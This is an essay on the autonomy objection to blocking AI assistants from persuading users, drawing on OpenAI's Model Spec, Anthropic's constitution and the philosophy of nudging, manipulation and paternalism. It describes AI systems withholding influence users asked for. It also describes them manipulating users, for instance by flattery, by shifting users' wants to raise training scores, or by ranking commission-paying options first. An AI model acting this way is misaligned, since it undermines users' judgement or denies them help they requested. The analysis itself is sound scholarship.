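# Autonomy-based objections to blocking AI assistants from changing users' minds

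## The case for stopping assistants from changing minds, and the objection from autonomy

An AI assistant is a computer system, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude, that converses with people and gives them information, advice or help with tasks. People sometimes come away from these conversations believing or wanting something new. A developer who worries about this can try to prevent it with a "block", which is either a rule telling the assistant not to change users' minds or a penalty in training when users' views or wants shift. According to the objection from autonomy, a block disrespects the people it is meant to protect, because running your own mind includes deciding who gets to argue with you. Long before such assistants existed, philosophers and economists had a similar dispute over "nudges", which are ways of presenting options that predictably steer people's choices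 without taking any option away.

### "Don't try to change anyone's mind"

On May 8, 2024, OpenAI published the first draft of its Model Spec, a public description of how the company wants its models to behave. One of its ten default behaviours was "Don't try to change anyone's mind". The core of the rule, as stated in OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024), is that the assistant should aim to "inform, not influence", while making users feel heard and their opinions respected. OpenAI expected facts to conflict with this aim only in extreme cases, when the assistant was to present the facts and acknowledge that users can believe whatever they want.

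OpenAI illustrated the rule with the example of a user who believes the Earth is flat. In the approved reply, the assistant mentions that some people believe this, reports the scientific consensus that the Earth is roughly a sphere, and asks why the user brings it up. When the user insists, the assistant answers that everyone is entitled to their own beliefs and that it isn't there to persuade them. OpenAI also gave an example of a reply to avoid, in which the assistant apologises, refuses to agree, and calls the belief a misconception that contradicts well-established evidence. The assistant conveys the scientific position in both replies, but it tells the user they are wrong only in the rejected one.

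The full draft, OpenAI (2024), includes a harder case, in which a user asks whether it is bad to take fentanyl twice a week. The approved answer describes the risk of overdose and addiction and suggests a healthcare provider or a support group. In the rejected answer, the assistant says it cannot in good conscience endorse the habit. OpenAI conceded in the same passage that information alone may influence a user, and advised the assistant to act like a talented, high-integrity employee advising a manager. That analogy fits poorly with the rule. A good employee who sees the boss about to make a mistake recommends a change of course, rather than only supplying information, and then accepts the boss's decision. OpenAI asked roughly the same of the assistant elsewhere in the draft.

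The instruction was also not absolute. OpenAI separated rules, which nobody could override in conversation, from defaults, which could be overridden by users and by the business customers who build products on its models. Under the same heading, it told the assistant to argue for almost any position on request, and gave the case for having at least four children as one example. A user could therefore get a persuasive essay, but OpenAI gave no example of a user who wanted the assistant to try to change the user's own mind.

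OpenAI asked for comments on this principle because it was unsure how far a model is responsible for not reinforcing misinformation. In *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called the default weird and objected to its premise: "If information changes someone's mind, that is a feature." He added that it could only be a default, since a user who asks to have his mind changed, like the man with the "change my mind" sign, should get what he asks for. He found the fentanyl answer accurate but disingenuous, a long-winded way of telling the user to stop without saying so directly. Because the user had asked whether the habit was bad, he thought the assistant should say yes and explain why. He also said of OpenAI's companion default, which is to take an objective point of view, that having no opinion can itself be a very strong opinion and that choosing not to decide is still a choice.

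OpenAI had already granted part of this on paper, since users could override defaults. Mowshowitz replied that many of the defaults worked as rules in practice. But his own redraft of the Spec also starts from restraint, with a default against offering uncertain opinions or advice unless the user asks.

### What OpenAI put in its place

In February 2025 OpenAI dropped the rule and wrote a chapter called "Seek the truth together", which tells the assistant never to steer users "in pursuit of an agenda of its own" (OpenAI, 2025). Its examples of steering include psychological manipulation, hiding relevant facts, leaving out certain viewpoints and refusing to engage with controversial topics. OpenAI explains the last example in a separate guideline, where it says that refusing to discuss a polarising subject implicitly endorses the status quo.

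In one new example, a user declares that taxes are bad and adds "Change my mind." The assistant should now make the case for taxes. OpenAI marks as a violation the reply that the user is entitled to their opinion and the assistant isn't there to convince them, which is nearly the reply it had recommended for the flat-Earth user nine months before. But the tax sceptic, unlike the flat-Earther, asked for an argument. OpenAI notes that *most* persuasion is permitted by request.

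Much of the old rule still applied to users who don't ask. OpenAI wanted the assistant to support users' explorations "without attempting to influence or constrain their conclusions", because it considered forming opinions a core part of human autonomy. On contested moral questions such as euthanasia, the assistant should lay out the context and take no side, but it should state clearly that slavery and genocide are wrong. On factual questions, it should emphasise the positions with the strongest scientific support. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) describes this as a balance between not steering users and giving them critical feedback when appropriate. These two aims are in tension, because people who give critical feedback usually hope it will change something.

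### Current rules, and who can change them

OpenAI has revised the Spec several times since. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, a change in September 2025 made the ranking of instructions clearer. Root instructions come from OpenAI, and nobody can override them in a conversation. System instructions, also from OpenAI, rank next, followed by instructions from business customers, then those from users, then guidelines. In the October 27, 2025 edition, OpenAI (2025) explained that it puts as many instructions as it can at the guideline level to "avoid being paternalistic". It gave the instructions closest to this topic the following levels:

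| Instruction in the October 2025 edition | Level | Can a user change it? |
|---|---|---|
| Support users' ties to other people, and help them decide without deciding for them | Root | No |
| Take an objective point of view | User | Yes, by asking explicitly |
| Argue for any point on the opinion spectrum when asked | User | Yes, by asking explicitly |
| Don't flatter, and don't agree just to please | User | Yes, by asking explicitly |
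| Don't avoid a topic merely because it is sensitive | Guideline | Yes, even by implication |

Business customers outrank users, so they can block changes that users could otherwise make. All of this comes second to OpenAI's commitment not to let its models be used for targeted or large-scale manipulation, or for undermining human autonomy.

The root-level entry in the table shows how a block can remain even after assistants are allowed to persuade. OpenAI illustrates it with a user who is no longer sure about a boyfriend and asks, "Should I break up with him?" The approved answer tells the user that only they can decide, then offers a question to help them think. The rejected answer is a blunt yes, which is poor on any view because the assistant knows almost nothing about the couple. But someone who has described the relationship at length and wants a frank verdict is asking for something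 that reasonable friends provide, and OpenAI gives no way to switch off a root-level instruction. In the same edition, OpenAI also keeps a trace of the 2024 wording by telling the assistant that it may explain that a theory has no factual support but should not try to persuade the user.

The newest edition of the Model Spec, dated October 29, 2026, reorganises the guidance around five values, one of which is human agency (OpenAI, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI also added defaults on supporting that agency, by which it means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. This aim differs from leaving people's minds alone, because someone who learns to spot a bad statistical argument will probably hold different opinions afterwards. In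 *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the new Spec with the old one and judged them philosophically and practically similar. His main complaint was that many of the new examples have overdetermined answers, and so give little help with difficult cases.

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, instead limits how Claude may influence people. Claude should not exploit psychological weaknesses or bypass a person's rational agency, and should appeal to emotion or self-interest only where the appeal is accurate and relevant. Anthropic adds that if Claude would be uncomfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone, something has probably gone wrong. Claude may therefore try to change someone's mind with good reasons, though on hot-button political questions it should by default keep its own opinions to itself. Users can adjust some defaults,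 for instance by asking for blunt or harsh feedback.

### Penalising changed preferences in training

The second kind of block acts before any conversation begins. Developers train an assistant partly by scoring what it does and adjusting it so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. If the score reflects how satisfied users are over a long period, the assistant can raise it either by serving people's existing wants better or by shifting those wants towards things that are easier to supply. Training will make the assistant shift people's wants if doing so raises the score, even if nobody intends it.

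Researchers have worked on ways to keep recommender systems, the programs that choose what appears in a feed, from changing what users want. The designer estimates what users would have wanted without the system's influence, estimates what they want after using it, and lowers the system's score according to the gap. Choosing the first estimate, called the baseline, is itself a hard problem.

Unlike a written rule about what the assistant does, a penalty of this sort targets the assistant's effect on the user, and this difference matters to the objection. A rule can include the exception "unless the user asks." A penalty on the size of a shift in the user's views applies equally whether flattery or a good argument caused the shift, unless the designer finds a way to tell them apart. Users also can't lift the penalty by asking, because training is over by the time they use the assistant. The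 distinction between the two kinds of block isn't perfectly sharp, since OpenAI meant its 2024 draft as guidance for the people who produce training data.

### Why a developer might want a block

Assistants are good at persuading people. They can answer most objections within seconds, they don't get tired or offended, and they can fit an argument to whatever the user has revealed about themselves. Experiments confirm that conversations with them can shift opinions. People know to be on guard with a salesman, but they may not be with an assistant that has just helped them with a tax form or a rash.

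Another concern is scale, because hundreds of millions of people use these systems. A biased newspaper columnist reaches only the column's readers, while the same bias in a popular model would affect every conversation where the subject came up. An influence too small to harm any one user could still matter in a close election.

OpenAI ran into this problem when it asked the public about the Spec. For *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked alternative replies to the same prompts. About 80% of the time, their rankings agreed with those of a model applying the Spec. The disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and critiques of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI did not simply adopt what people preferred. Its reviewers also asked whether more permissive rules could enable mass manipulation, and they pointed out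 that a study of individual preferences on single prompts could not account for large-scale targeted political persuasion. This reasoning seems right to me as far as it goes, because each user can be content with a reply while the total effect is bad.

That reasoning is sound if the assistant pushes users in the same direction, since each user can be content with a reply while the total effect is bad. But if a million people each ask for the best case against their own opinion, the assistant pushes them in many different directions, and the worry about elections is much weaker.

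Commercial incentives are another reason to stop assistants from changing users' minds. In the 2024 draft OpenAI gave the example of a shop's assistant told to steer conversations towards the shop's own products. In 2025 OpenAI let business customers give an assistant a political slant, and conceded that users may not know about it. Flattery is a subtler case, because people tend to like a system that approves of them. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* lists an October 2026 update to reduce overly flattering language in replies to some ChatGPT users. This is evidence that the problem persists, but not that anyone wanted it. A firm that profits from its users' attention or purchases has reason to distrust its own judgement about which influence is good for them, and a block is one way to restrain itself. But a default that business customers can override doesn't restrain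 those customers. The commercial worry supports limits on what companies may make an assistant do to users much more directly than limits on what users may ask for.

The last reason is that welcome influence and manipulation are hard to tell apart from inside a conversation. OpenAI classed the fentanyl answer as informing, for example, while Mowshowitz read it as disguised advice. Even a user's request for influence doesn't always settle the matter. A user may ask for encouragement at a low moment and regret it the next day, or may want to be persuaded of something because the assistant has spent weeks making it attractive. A developer who can't sort these cases reliably may prefer a crude rule whose mistakes are predictable, but those mistakes still hurt people who wanted the influence and had good reason to.

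### Beliefs, preferences and whose business they are

A belief is something a person takes to be true, and a preference is what they want or would choose over something else. The fentanyl user may believe that two doses a week are fairly safe and may also prefer to keep using. New information can change only the belief, or it can change the preference too. A block on changing preferences therefore can't ignore beliefs.

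In the broad sense, an assistant influences a user whenever it affects their beliefs or preferences, by whatever route and whether or not anyone intended it. OpenAI's phrase "inform, not influence" needs a narrower sense, something like *trying* to persuade the user, because informing people is one of the most common ways of influencing them.

Autonomy means governing your own life by your own judgement. Philosophers disagree about what makes a judgement someone's own, and the answer affects which kinds of influence threaten autonomy. Paternalism is replacing another person's judgement with your own, for their good, on a matter that is theirs to decide. By this definition, a developer who stops an assistant from spreading election propaganda in order to protect other voters isn't being paternalistic towards the user, but one who stops it from talking a user into taking up running, in case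 the user later resents the change, probably is.

### The objection in two arguments

The case for blocking gives developers reasons to be cautious, but it doesn't show that users are wrong to want an assistant that argues with them. The objection from autonomy starts from this point.

1. Competent adults have authority over their own beliefs and preferences, including authority to decide whose arguments, coaching and challenges to let in.
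2. A block makes the assistant withhold influence that some users would welcome on reflection, or have explicitly asked for.
3. The developer does this for those users' own good, and so puts its judgement in place of theirs on a matter that is theirs to decide.
4. To treat competent adults in this way is to disrespect them, unless there is some special justification.
5. So, without such a justification, a block disrespects those users.

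A defender of blocking could reply that the developer is only leaving people's minds alone, not overriding anybody. The argument from unavoidable influence is meant to rule out this reply.

1. Whatever an assistant does when a user raises a question, whether it answers, hedges, changes the subject or refuses, makes some difference to what the user goes on to believe or want.
2. A developer who can foresee those differences and chooses among them is answerable for the choice, including the choice to have the assistant hold back.
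3. A policy is neutral only if it leaves users' beliefs and preferences as they would have been without any influence from the assistant.
4. So a block is not neutral. It selects one pattern of influence over others, and the developer has to defend it on its merits.

The argument from authority is weakest at the step from withholding to disrespect. Nobody normally owes you an argument, and a friend who won't discuss politics over dinner hasn't insulted you. The objector has to explain why a developer's decision, made in advance and for everyone, is different. The claim about motive is also open to challenge, since a developer may be protecting third parties or restraining itself. The argument also depends heavily on the users who ask for the influence. Their request is the best evidence that they welcome it, but the request has to express their judgement, and a developer can infer little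 from it about the many users who never asked. If persuasion and manipulation can be separated in practice, a developer could block manipulation and permit persuasion, and the objection would then apply only to blocks that stop both.

The first premise of the argument from unavoidable influence is partly a question of fact. A refusal may change what a user thinks about the topic, or only what they think of the assistant. The argument's definition of neutrality is easier to attack. People call a referee neutral for applying the same rules to both sides, even though the referee's decisions affect the score, so a block might be even-handed and still have effects. The problem recurs in training, where a designer who wants to penalise departures from "no influence" must first choose which behaviour counts as the baseline.

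Either argument could also hold without the other. If influence is unavoidable, defenders of a block can't justify it as leaving people alone, but it doesn't follow that the block wrongs anyone. And even if an assistant could avoid influencing its users altogether, someone who asked for a good argument and was refused would still have the complaint about authority.

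## Telling apart persuasion, nudging and manipulation

Blocking only manipulation would avoid much of the autonomy objection, but the assistant, or the people who score its replies in training, would need criteria for distinguishing manipulation from persuasion. Philosophers disagree about where the line falls, even for things an assistant does in almost every conversation, such as choosing an example or deciding what to mention first.

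### Persuasion, coercion and nudges

Rational persuasion means changing a mind by offering reasons and evidence that the person can assess. Coercion instead means limiting someone's acceptable choices to one, according to a definition that *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) takes from the philosopher Allen Wood. A robbery victim can think clearly and still hand over the wallet, because every other option is worse. An assistant that can only talk has little chance to coerce anyone, but a system that people rely on to show them their options could gain some coercive power by hiding a few.

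The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein gave the word "nudge" its current meaning in *Nudge* (2008). They define a nudge as "any aspect of the choice architecture that alters people's behavior in ...", provided that it forbids no option and doesn't significantly change anyone's economic incentives. Choice architecture is the arrangement of options, wording and defaults in which someone chooses. Avoiding a nudge must also take little effort or money. Putting fruit at eye level in a cafeteria is a nudge, but banning junk food isn't, because a ban removes an option. Thaler and Sunstein later also define a nudge as anything that significantly alters the behaviour of real people but would be ignored by Econs, an imaginary species of perfectly rational choosers.

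These two versions differ on whether giving someone information can be a nudge. Thaler and Sunstein count a doctor who describes treatments to a patient as a choice architect. If the doctor mentions a little-known side effect, and this predictably puts patients off the treatment, the doctor has nudged them under the original wording but not under the Econ version, because a perfectly rational patient would care about side effects too. The difference is large for an assistant, whose choice architecture consists almost entirely of sentences, because nearly every useful thing it tells people could be a nudge under the original wording.

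Both versions concern behaviour, but a block may also cover beliefs. Grundmann's *The Possibility of Epistemic Nudging* extends nudging to beliefs. A nudger can sometimes lead a person who doesn't respond to evidence to a true belief by triggering the automatic mental habits that nudges normally use to steer choices.

### Persuading people and shaping their choices

Thaler and Sunstein thought nudges were a mild form of paternalism because people stay free to choose otherwise. The philosophers Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch replied in a 2010 essay, quoted at length in Collins (2018), *Do nudges diminish autonomy?*, that a nudge can leave people's freedom intact and still reduce their autonomy, meaning their control over their own evaluations and deliberation. An employer who sets up a voluntary pension plan gives the staff a new option, and those who join do so mainly because it is there.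 If the employer designs the plan around the staff's known weaknesses in making decisions, contributions may be higher, but the result partly reflects the employer's tactics.

Hausman and Welch also imagine a government that flashes "Brush your teeth!" on television screens too briefly for viewers to notice. They think this might threaten liberty, broadly understood, more than a law that punishes drivers for not wearing seat belts. A driver who grudgingly buckles up has still chosen to do so, though from a reduced set of options, whereas a viewer who picks up a toothbrush hasn't had the chance to consider the government's message.

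Hausman and Welch allow that rational persuasion might always involve some shaping of choices, as when someone wins an argument because of a soft smile or an air of authority. Even then, there would still be a "huge difference in aim and attitude" between trying to convince people with facts and valid arguments and trying to profit from their inattention. Good intentions don't remove this difference. Hausman (2022), in *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges*, points out that paternalistic nudges correct flaws in deliberation by relying on the same mental mechanisms that create them. He adds that the nudger needs some standard for calling a choice flawed.

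Persuasion and manipulation are hard to tell apart by aim when the speaker is an AI assistant. The assistant may have no attitude towards the user, or none that anyone knows how to detect, and the developer's aims may not match what training produced. People can't infer the aim from the reply either, because an honest adviser and a manipulator could write the same true sentence.

### What makes influence manipulative

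Manipulation wrongs people by subverting their judgement, and the main dispute is over whether it has to be hidden. Carroll and colleagues report a definition from Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum, in which a manipulator intentionally and covertly influences someone's decisions by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. You need to know that somebody is trying to sway you before you can discount what they tell you, argue back or choose to go along with it, and so reach a decision that is your own. A manipulator doesn't have to lie. Carroll and colleagues give the example of someone who tells you about real, recent plane crashes to stop you from taking a flight.

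Other philosophers deny that manipulation must be hidden, because knowing about a weakness doesn't always remove it. Most people know that a bakery leaves its door open so that the smell will draw them in, and some still buy a bun. On this view, influence is manipulative if it undermines someone's ability to choose in line with their own goals, for example by exploiting a passing mood or a common bias. Carroll and colleagues list pressure among the usual ways of characterising manipulation, and pressure often works in the open, as when a relative tries to get you to agree to something by bringing up everything they have done for you. A defender of the hidden-influence account could answer that if you give in, you have knowingly acted on a bad reason and so haven't been manipulated. This seems right about the bakery, but less convincing about a relative who has kept up the pressure for a month.

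Lichtenberg (2016), in *For Your Own Good*, doubts that manipulation has a single defining feature. The practices people call manipulative may bear a family resemblance, with overlapping features but none common to all. Lichtenberg therefore prefers to ask what is troubling about each particular practice. A developer who took this advice would list forbidden tactics instead of seeking a general definition.

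For AI systems, Carroll and colleagues collect four criteria, and they find problems with every one.

- **Incentives.** A system has an incentive to influence people in some way if doing so would raise its score in training. Researchers can draw the links from the system's decisions, through the things those decisions affect, to the score. If one path runs through the user's mood, the system has an incentive to control that mood. But a system may never learn to act on an incentive. It may also pick up manipulative habits by imitating the novels in its training text, which nobody would discover by studying the score alone.
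- **Intent.** Carroll and colleagues speak of intent when people can make sense of a system's behaviour as reasoning or planning towards some objective, and they stress that this implies nothing about a mind. Researchers have no agreed way to measure it. Leaving it out has a cost too, because a system that hit on a harmful trick once, by accident, while trying things out in training would then count as a manipulator.
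- **Covertness.** This is the degree to which a person is unaware of how the system is trying to change them. Hardly anyone understands how an assistant arrives at its words, so if that kind of ignorance is enough, all its influence is covert.
- **Harm.** On one definition, an action harms someone if they would have been better off overall without it. To apply it, a developer has to estimate what would have happened otherwise and decide which changes are bad, and both steps are open to political dispute.

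Carroll and colleagues think that manipulation probably requires covertness. If a person knows about an influence and meaningfully accepts it, they call it persuasion, and if the person knows about it and doesn't accept it, they call it coercion. The claim about coercion can't be right on the definition they take from Wood, because a user who notices that an assistant is flattering them, and dislikes it, still has every option they had before.

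Some researchers have proposed avoiding these difficulties by treating all intentional influence as manipulation. Carroll and colleagues object that a program that chooses maths exercises to help pupils learn more would then count as manipulative, since it would be useless if it didn't change what pupils believe.

### Do nudges bypass reason?

Hausman and Welch's contrast makes most sense if persuasion appeals to a person's reason and nudges bypass it. The philosopher Neil Levy rejects that view in *Nudge, nudge, wink, wink* (2019), arguing that well-designed nudges give people reasons. In a shorter essay for The Philosophers' Magazine, Levy traces the mistake to a popular theory that divides the mind into slow, conscious reflection and quick, automatic processes. Both supporters and critics of nudging have assumed that only reflection is rational.

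Levy instead defines reasoning broadly, as the capacity to respond appropriately to information. Quick processes often do this. For example, people tend to stick with the default option on a form, and there is evidence that they take the default as an implicit recommendation. Following a recommendation is usually sensible if you know little about the subject. People also make predictable mistakes when they reflect. They tend to accept an invalid argument when they already believe its conclusion, and expert handball players pick worse options when they have time to think. Levy concludes that arguments and nudges can be judged by the same test, since either can mislead people with bad or unsuitable information or respect them by giving them good reasons.

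Parmer (2023), in *Nudges, Nudging, and Self-Guidance Under the Influence*, sympathises with Levy's view but finds a gap in it. A cigarette advertisement can draw attention to the fact that some attractive people smoke, which is no reason to buy cigarettes. Levy would say that the customer's reasoning mechanism has malfunctioned. To defend that explanation without arguing in a circle, Levy needs an account of what the mechanism does when it works properly, and calling it fast and automatic only describes its symptoms.

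Under Parmer's own definition, someone can respond to a nudge and still reason well. A nudge is any feature of a situation that enables a person's disposition to decide by a heuristic, a rule of thumb that uses only part of the available information. Examples are taking the first acceptable option and doing nothing if you can't make an informed decision. Parmer argues that many heuristics are good rules, and that people can drop them when they see a better way to decide.

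Even so, a designer can count on people to reason well and use that to lead them where the designer wants. For example, a travel assistant might always list first the decent hotel that pays it the highest commission. Its users sensibly take the first acceptable hotel, and the company profits from their good habit. If Parmer is right, a developer can't show that an influence isn't manipulative merely by showing that it worked through the user's reasoning.

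### The same odds in different words

Parmer describes a surgeon who wants a patient to agree to an operation for throat cancer. Recovery will be painful, the patient will need a feeding tube for a long time, and the surgeon suspects that he will give these difficulties too much weight. She can tell him that four out of five comparable patients are free of cancer for at least five years, or that one in five continues to suffer from it. She will explain the difficulties either way, but she has good reason to think that the first wording makes consent more likely.

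An Econ would treat the two sentences alike, so the choice of wording is a nudge. If the surgeon chooses the survival figure to get consent, Hausman and Welch would call this shaping the patient's choice. Levy would reply that the wording carries information, because a surgeon who mentions the survivors signals that she thinks well of the operation. This is plausible for an honest surgeon, but a clinic that needs the fee could use the same words, and its patients would pick up the same signal. An assistant's wording may reflect only how people usually phrase such figures, so a user could infer a recommendation that nobody made.

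Giving both figures is probably fairest, but the assistant would still have to put one first. Lichtenberg retells a case from the legal scholar William Simon, who as a young lawyer advised a housekeeper charged with leaving the scene of a minor traffic accident. Simon insisted that the decision about a plea deal was hers. He explained the deal's advantages, then its disadvantages, and ended by saying that accepting "wouldn't be total justice". She was ready to refuse it. A more experienced colleague then covered the same considerations, but left the disadvantages of a trial until last, said slightly more about the remote possibility of jail, and omitted the remark about justice. This time the housekeeper took the deal.

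Lichtenberg concludes that, in practice, people can rarely inform someone without also nudging them. The case supports this as a claim about effects, because Simon couldn't find a way to present the facts that didn't itself influence his client. It does less to undermine Hausman and Welch's point about aims, because he was trying to leave the choice to the client.

### Four replies to a user who doubts a vaccine

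Suppose a 68-year-old user tells an assistant that they doubt the shingles vaccine is worth having. Suppose also that the vaccine would in fact be good for this user, and that any facts the assistant mentions are true. It might reply in one of four ways:

- It lists the main studies, with their findings on protection and side effects.
- It tells the story of a man of the same age who skipped the vaccine and spent a year in pain.
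- It mentions that most people of the user's age have had the vaccine.
- It tells the user that they are obviously too intelligent to fall for the usual worries.

| Reply | Rational persuasion? | A nudge, on the Econ version? | Manipulation, if it must be hidden? | Manipulation, if it can be open? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of studies | Yes | No | Only if the selection conceals an aim | Only if it exploits a weakness, such as deference to an expert tone |
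| True story | In part, since one case is weak evidence | Yes, so far as it moves the user more than one case should | Only if the user can't tell why the assistant chose it | Yes, if it works by frightening the user out of weighing the odds |
| What most people do | Disputed | Only so far as it goes beyond the evidence in others' choices | Only if the user can't tell why the assistant mentions it | Yes, if it works through the wish to fit in |
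| Flattery | No | Yes | Yes, unless the user sees through it | Yes |

The accounts agree most about the list, but an assistant could still assemble a misleading one from true findings, just as someone could frighten a traveller with real plane crashes. Tone also matters, and Carroll and colleagues discuss the possibility that assistants sound authoritative even when they are wrong because the people who rated their answers in training were swayed by confident language.

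The story is harder to classify. Lichtenberg taught the arguments about the death penalty for years and saw few students change their minds. Then a lawyer, Mike Millemann, visited several of the classes and described one appeal he had worked on. The students were spellbound, and many rushed up afterwards to ask how they could do the same work. Millemann had told them what it is like to defend someone who faces execution, which is surely relevant. But he left out the families of murder victims, whom a full treatment would have included.

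The same remedy works badly for the vaccine. The assistant could balance its story with a true one about somebody who had a severe reaction, but if such reactions are much rarer than bad cases of shingles, telling both would make the risks look equal. Giving the odds along with the story would be better. The story would still have extra force, but it isn't obvious that this force should be removed. Carroll and colleagues observe that graphic pictures of the dangers of smoking don't clearly seem manipulative, even when smokers learn nothing new from them. They also cite a proposed definition of manipulation whose proposers admit that it might wrongly include stories that play on the emotions.

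Levy differs from Hausman and Welch on the reply about what most people do. Levy thinks it can be a reason, because other people's choices are some evidence about what is worth choosing. Hausman and Welch would ask whether the assistant is offering that evidence or exploiting the user's wish to conform. On Parmer's account, the user may be following a decent rule of thumb, and what matters is whether they can set it aside when it doesn't fit, for instance because they have an allergy most people don't.

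Levy, like everyone else, can condemn an assistant that flatters a user's intelligence to get them to have a vaccine, since being intelligent is no reason to have one. But under two of the definitions, some of this flattery isn't manipulation. If manipulation must be hidden, a user who recognises the compliment as a tactic and warms to it anyway hasn't been manipulated. If it must leave the person worse off, this user hasn't been manipulated either, because the vaccine is good for them. A developer could count the loss of autonomy itself as a harm, but would then need a separate account of which influences reduce autonomy.

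### What a block would catch

A developer who wanted to stop every disputed case would have to forbid the story, the remark about other people and the surgeon's choice of wording, because they can influence people through more than the strength of the evidence. But the order, tone and selection of a list of studies can do the same, so a rule that covered all such effects would leave the assistant unable to answer the user's doubt. A training penalty on changes in users' beliefs would be largest for the list of studies if that were the most convincing of the four replies.

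A narrower block could forbid lies, flattery and any tactic that the assistant couldn't openly admit to. Anthropic's disclosure test for Claude is close to this and fits the hidden-influence account. The assistant could still argue, and users would lose little unless they had asked for the forbidden tactics. But it could also still tell a frightening story if it was open about why, and quote the survival figure without anyone noticing that the wording mattered. The developer would have to settle those cases one at a time, for example by requiring the assistant to give the odds alongside any story about a medical risk.

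## Can refusing to influence someone disrespect them?

A developer who doesn't want to settle disputed cases one at a time can stop the assistant from trying to change anyone's mind, whatever the user asks for. The argument from authority applies most directly to this blanket block. If competent adults are entitled to decide whose arguments they hear, the developer has made a decision that was theirs to make. Anyone making this argument must still defend the claim that it is disrespectful to decide for users because you think they are poor judges.

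The objection that withholding persuasion disrespects users depends on the developer's motive. If a company removed persuasion from its assistant to save computing costs, users would lose the same arguments, but the company wouldn't have decided that users were unfit to hear them. The objector has to explain why that decision is an insult, even though the developer only withholds arguments.

### What makes an act paternalistic

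In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*, Gerald Dworkin proposes that you act paternalistically towards someone if your act or omission interferes with their liberty or autonomy, they haven't consented, and you do it only because you believe it will benefit them. Since omissions count, a block could be paternalistic, but it's unclear whether it interferes with the user's liberty or autonomy. Dworkin's clear cases of interference include withholding information that a person has a right to have. He is less sure about a father who doubts that one of his children can handle money, and so leaves that child's share to a sibling to use in the child's interest. The child had no legal claim to the money and is as free as before. A user who asks for an argument and doesn't get one seems to be in the same position, unless paying for the assistant gives them some claim to the argument.

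*Libertarian Paternalism and the Authority Of The Autonomous Person* (Koepke, 2013) quotes in full Seana Shiffrin's definition of paternalism, which doesn't require interference. Shiffrin focuses on whether someone substitutes their own judgement for another person's and regards their own judgement or agency as in some way superior. In one of Shiffrin's examples, a person refuses to help someone with a carpentry project because the other relies too much on help and would benefit from working alone. The refusal is paternalistic even though it takes away no freedom. Shiffrin would not consider it paternalistic to give the other person these reasons and persuade them to try alone.

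On Shiffrin's account, a paternalist need not be concerned with anyone's welfare. A colleague who takes over your question at a talk because she can put it better than you can is acting paternalistically, even if she cares only about the quality of the discussion. Similarly, a developer who blocks an assistant from changing users' minds may want to protect the accuracy of their beliefs rather than their happiness. The block still fits Shiffrin's definition if it rests on distrust of users' judgement.

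As Turner (2024) reconstructs his argument in *Paternalism at a Distance*, Jonathan Quong holds that such distrust is disrespectful because a paternalist treats adults as if they couldn't rationally pursue their own good, and so denies or diminishes their moral status as free and equal citizens. Turner replies that a low opinion of someone's judgement needn't deny their status, since everyone makes mistakes in reasoning and people can have equal moral status without being equally good at choosing. But Turner accepts that singling people out as poor judges can lower their standing with others.

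Quong and Turner also disagree about rules that treat everyone alike. Suppose a friend offers you $50 to visit a natural park, hoping you will learn to appreciate it. Quong thinks this is easier to justify than a government subsidy for park visits, because your friend knows you, whereas the government treats all its citizens as if they needed the incentive. Turner thinks the subsidy is more respectful, since the government hasn't made a judgement about anyone in particular.

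On Quong's view, a blanket block is worse than an assistant that works out which users can cope with an argument. Turner's view seems more plausible. Most people would rather be subject to a general rule than discover that the assistant debates with their colleagues but has classed them as too suggestible. But Turner's defence depends on the developer not having judged anyone individually, and it weakens when a user asks to be challenged. That user has claimed to be able to handle it, and the rule overrides the claim without anyone considering it.

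### Autonomy as authority

Koepke offers a different basis for the argument, called "autonomy as authority". It starts from the philosopher Joseph Raz's idea of an exclusionary reason, which is a reason not to act on certain other reasons. For example, if you promise to let your sister choose the restaurant, your promise rules out deciding based on your craving for noodles, rather than merely outweighing that craving.

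Koepke combines this with an argument from Groll's *Paternalism, Respect, and the Will*. Bob, a competent adult, refuses surgery he needs. His doctor agrees not to operate, but only because she has concluded that going against his wishes would be bad for him overall. Groll thinks Bob could rightly be upset, even though he gets what he wants, because the doctor has treated his refusal as one piece of evidence about his welfare. His refusal should have settled the matter by taking his welfare out of her deliberation. Carl needs the same surgery but lacks the capacity to decide about it, so the doctor may weigh his wishes along with everything else that is good for him.

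A person can have this authority without having formed a view on the matter. Suppose Ernest is in debt, and his friend Sabina secretly pays some of it off without wondering whether he would want her to. She hasn't gone against his will, because he has never considered asking her, but she has bypassed his will on a matter that was his business.

Koepke uses this account against Thaler and Sunstein's defence of nudging. They treat freedom of choice as contributing to some people's welfare. Bob's doctor should treat Carl this way, but not Bob. They also tend to prefer a well-chosen default to making people choose for themselves, because the default is more likely to produce the better result. In Koepke's example, Casey snacks absent-mindedly while writing essays, and her roommate secretly moves the healthy food to the front of the cupboards. Casey could reasonably be annoyed, even though all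 the crisps are still there.

Thaler and Sunstein reply that people often don't want to choose. A diner who asks a waiter to pick a good wine won't be pleased if the waiter tells them to decide for themselves. Koepke answers that the diner has already chosen to defer to the waiter, whereas a government that sets a default never asks people whether they want its recommendation. Koepke's answer supports giving an assistant's verdict to a user who wants one. OpenAI's approved reply to "Should I break up with him?" tells the user that only they can decide. This seems to respect the user's authority, but it resembles the waiter's refusal because the user had used that authority to ask for an opinion.

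Autonomy as authority lets Bob forbid an operation, but it doesn't let him oblige a surgeon to perform one. Similarly, when a user asks for an argument, the developer can no longer refuse on the grounds that hearing it would be bad for the user. But the request doesn't rule out the developer's other reasons for refusing or oblige the developer to supply the argument.

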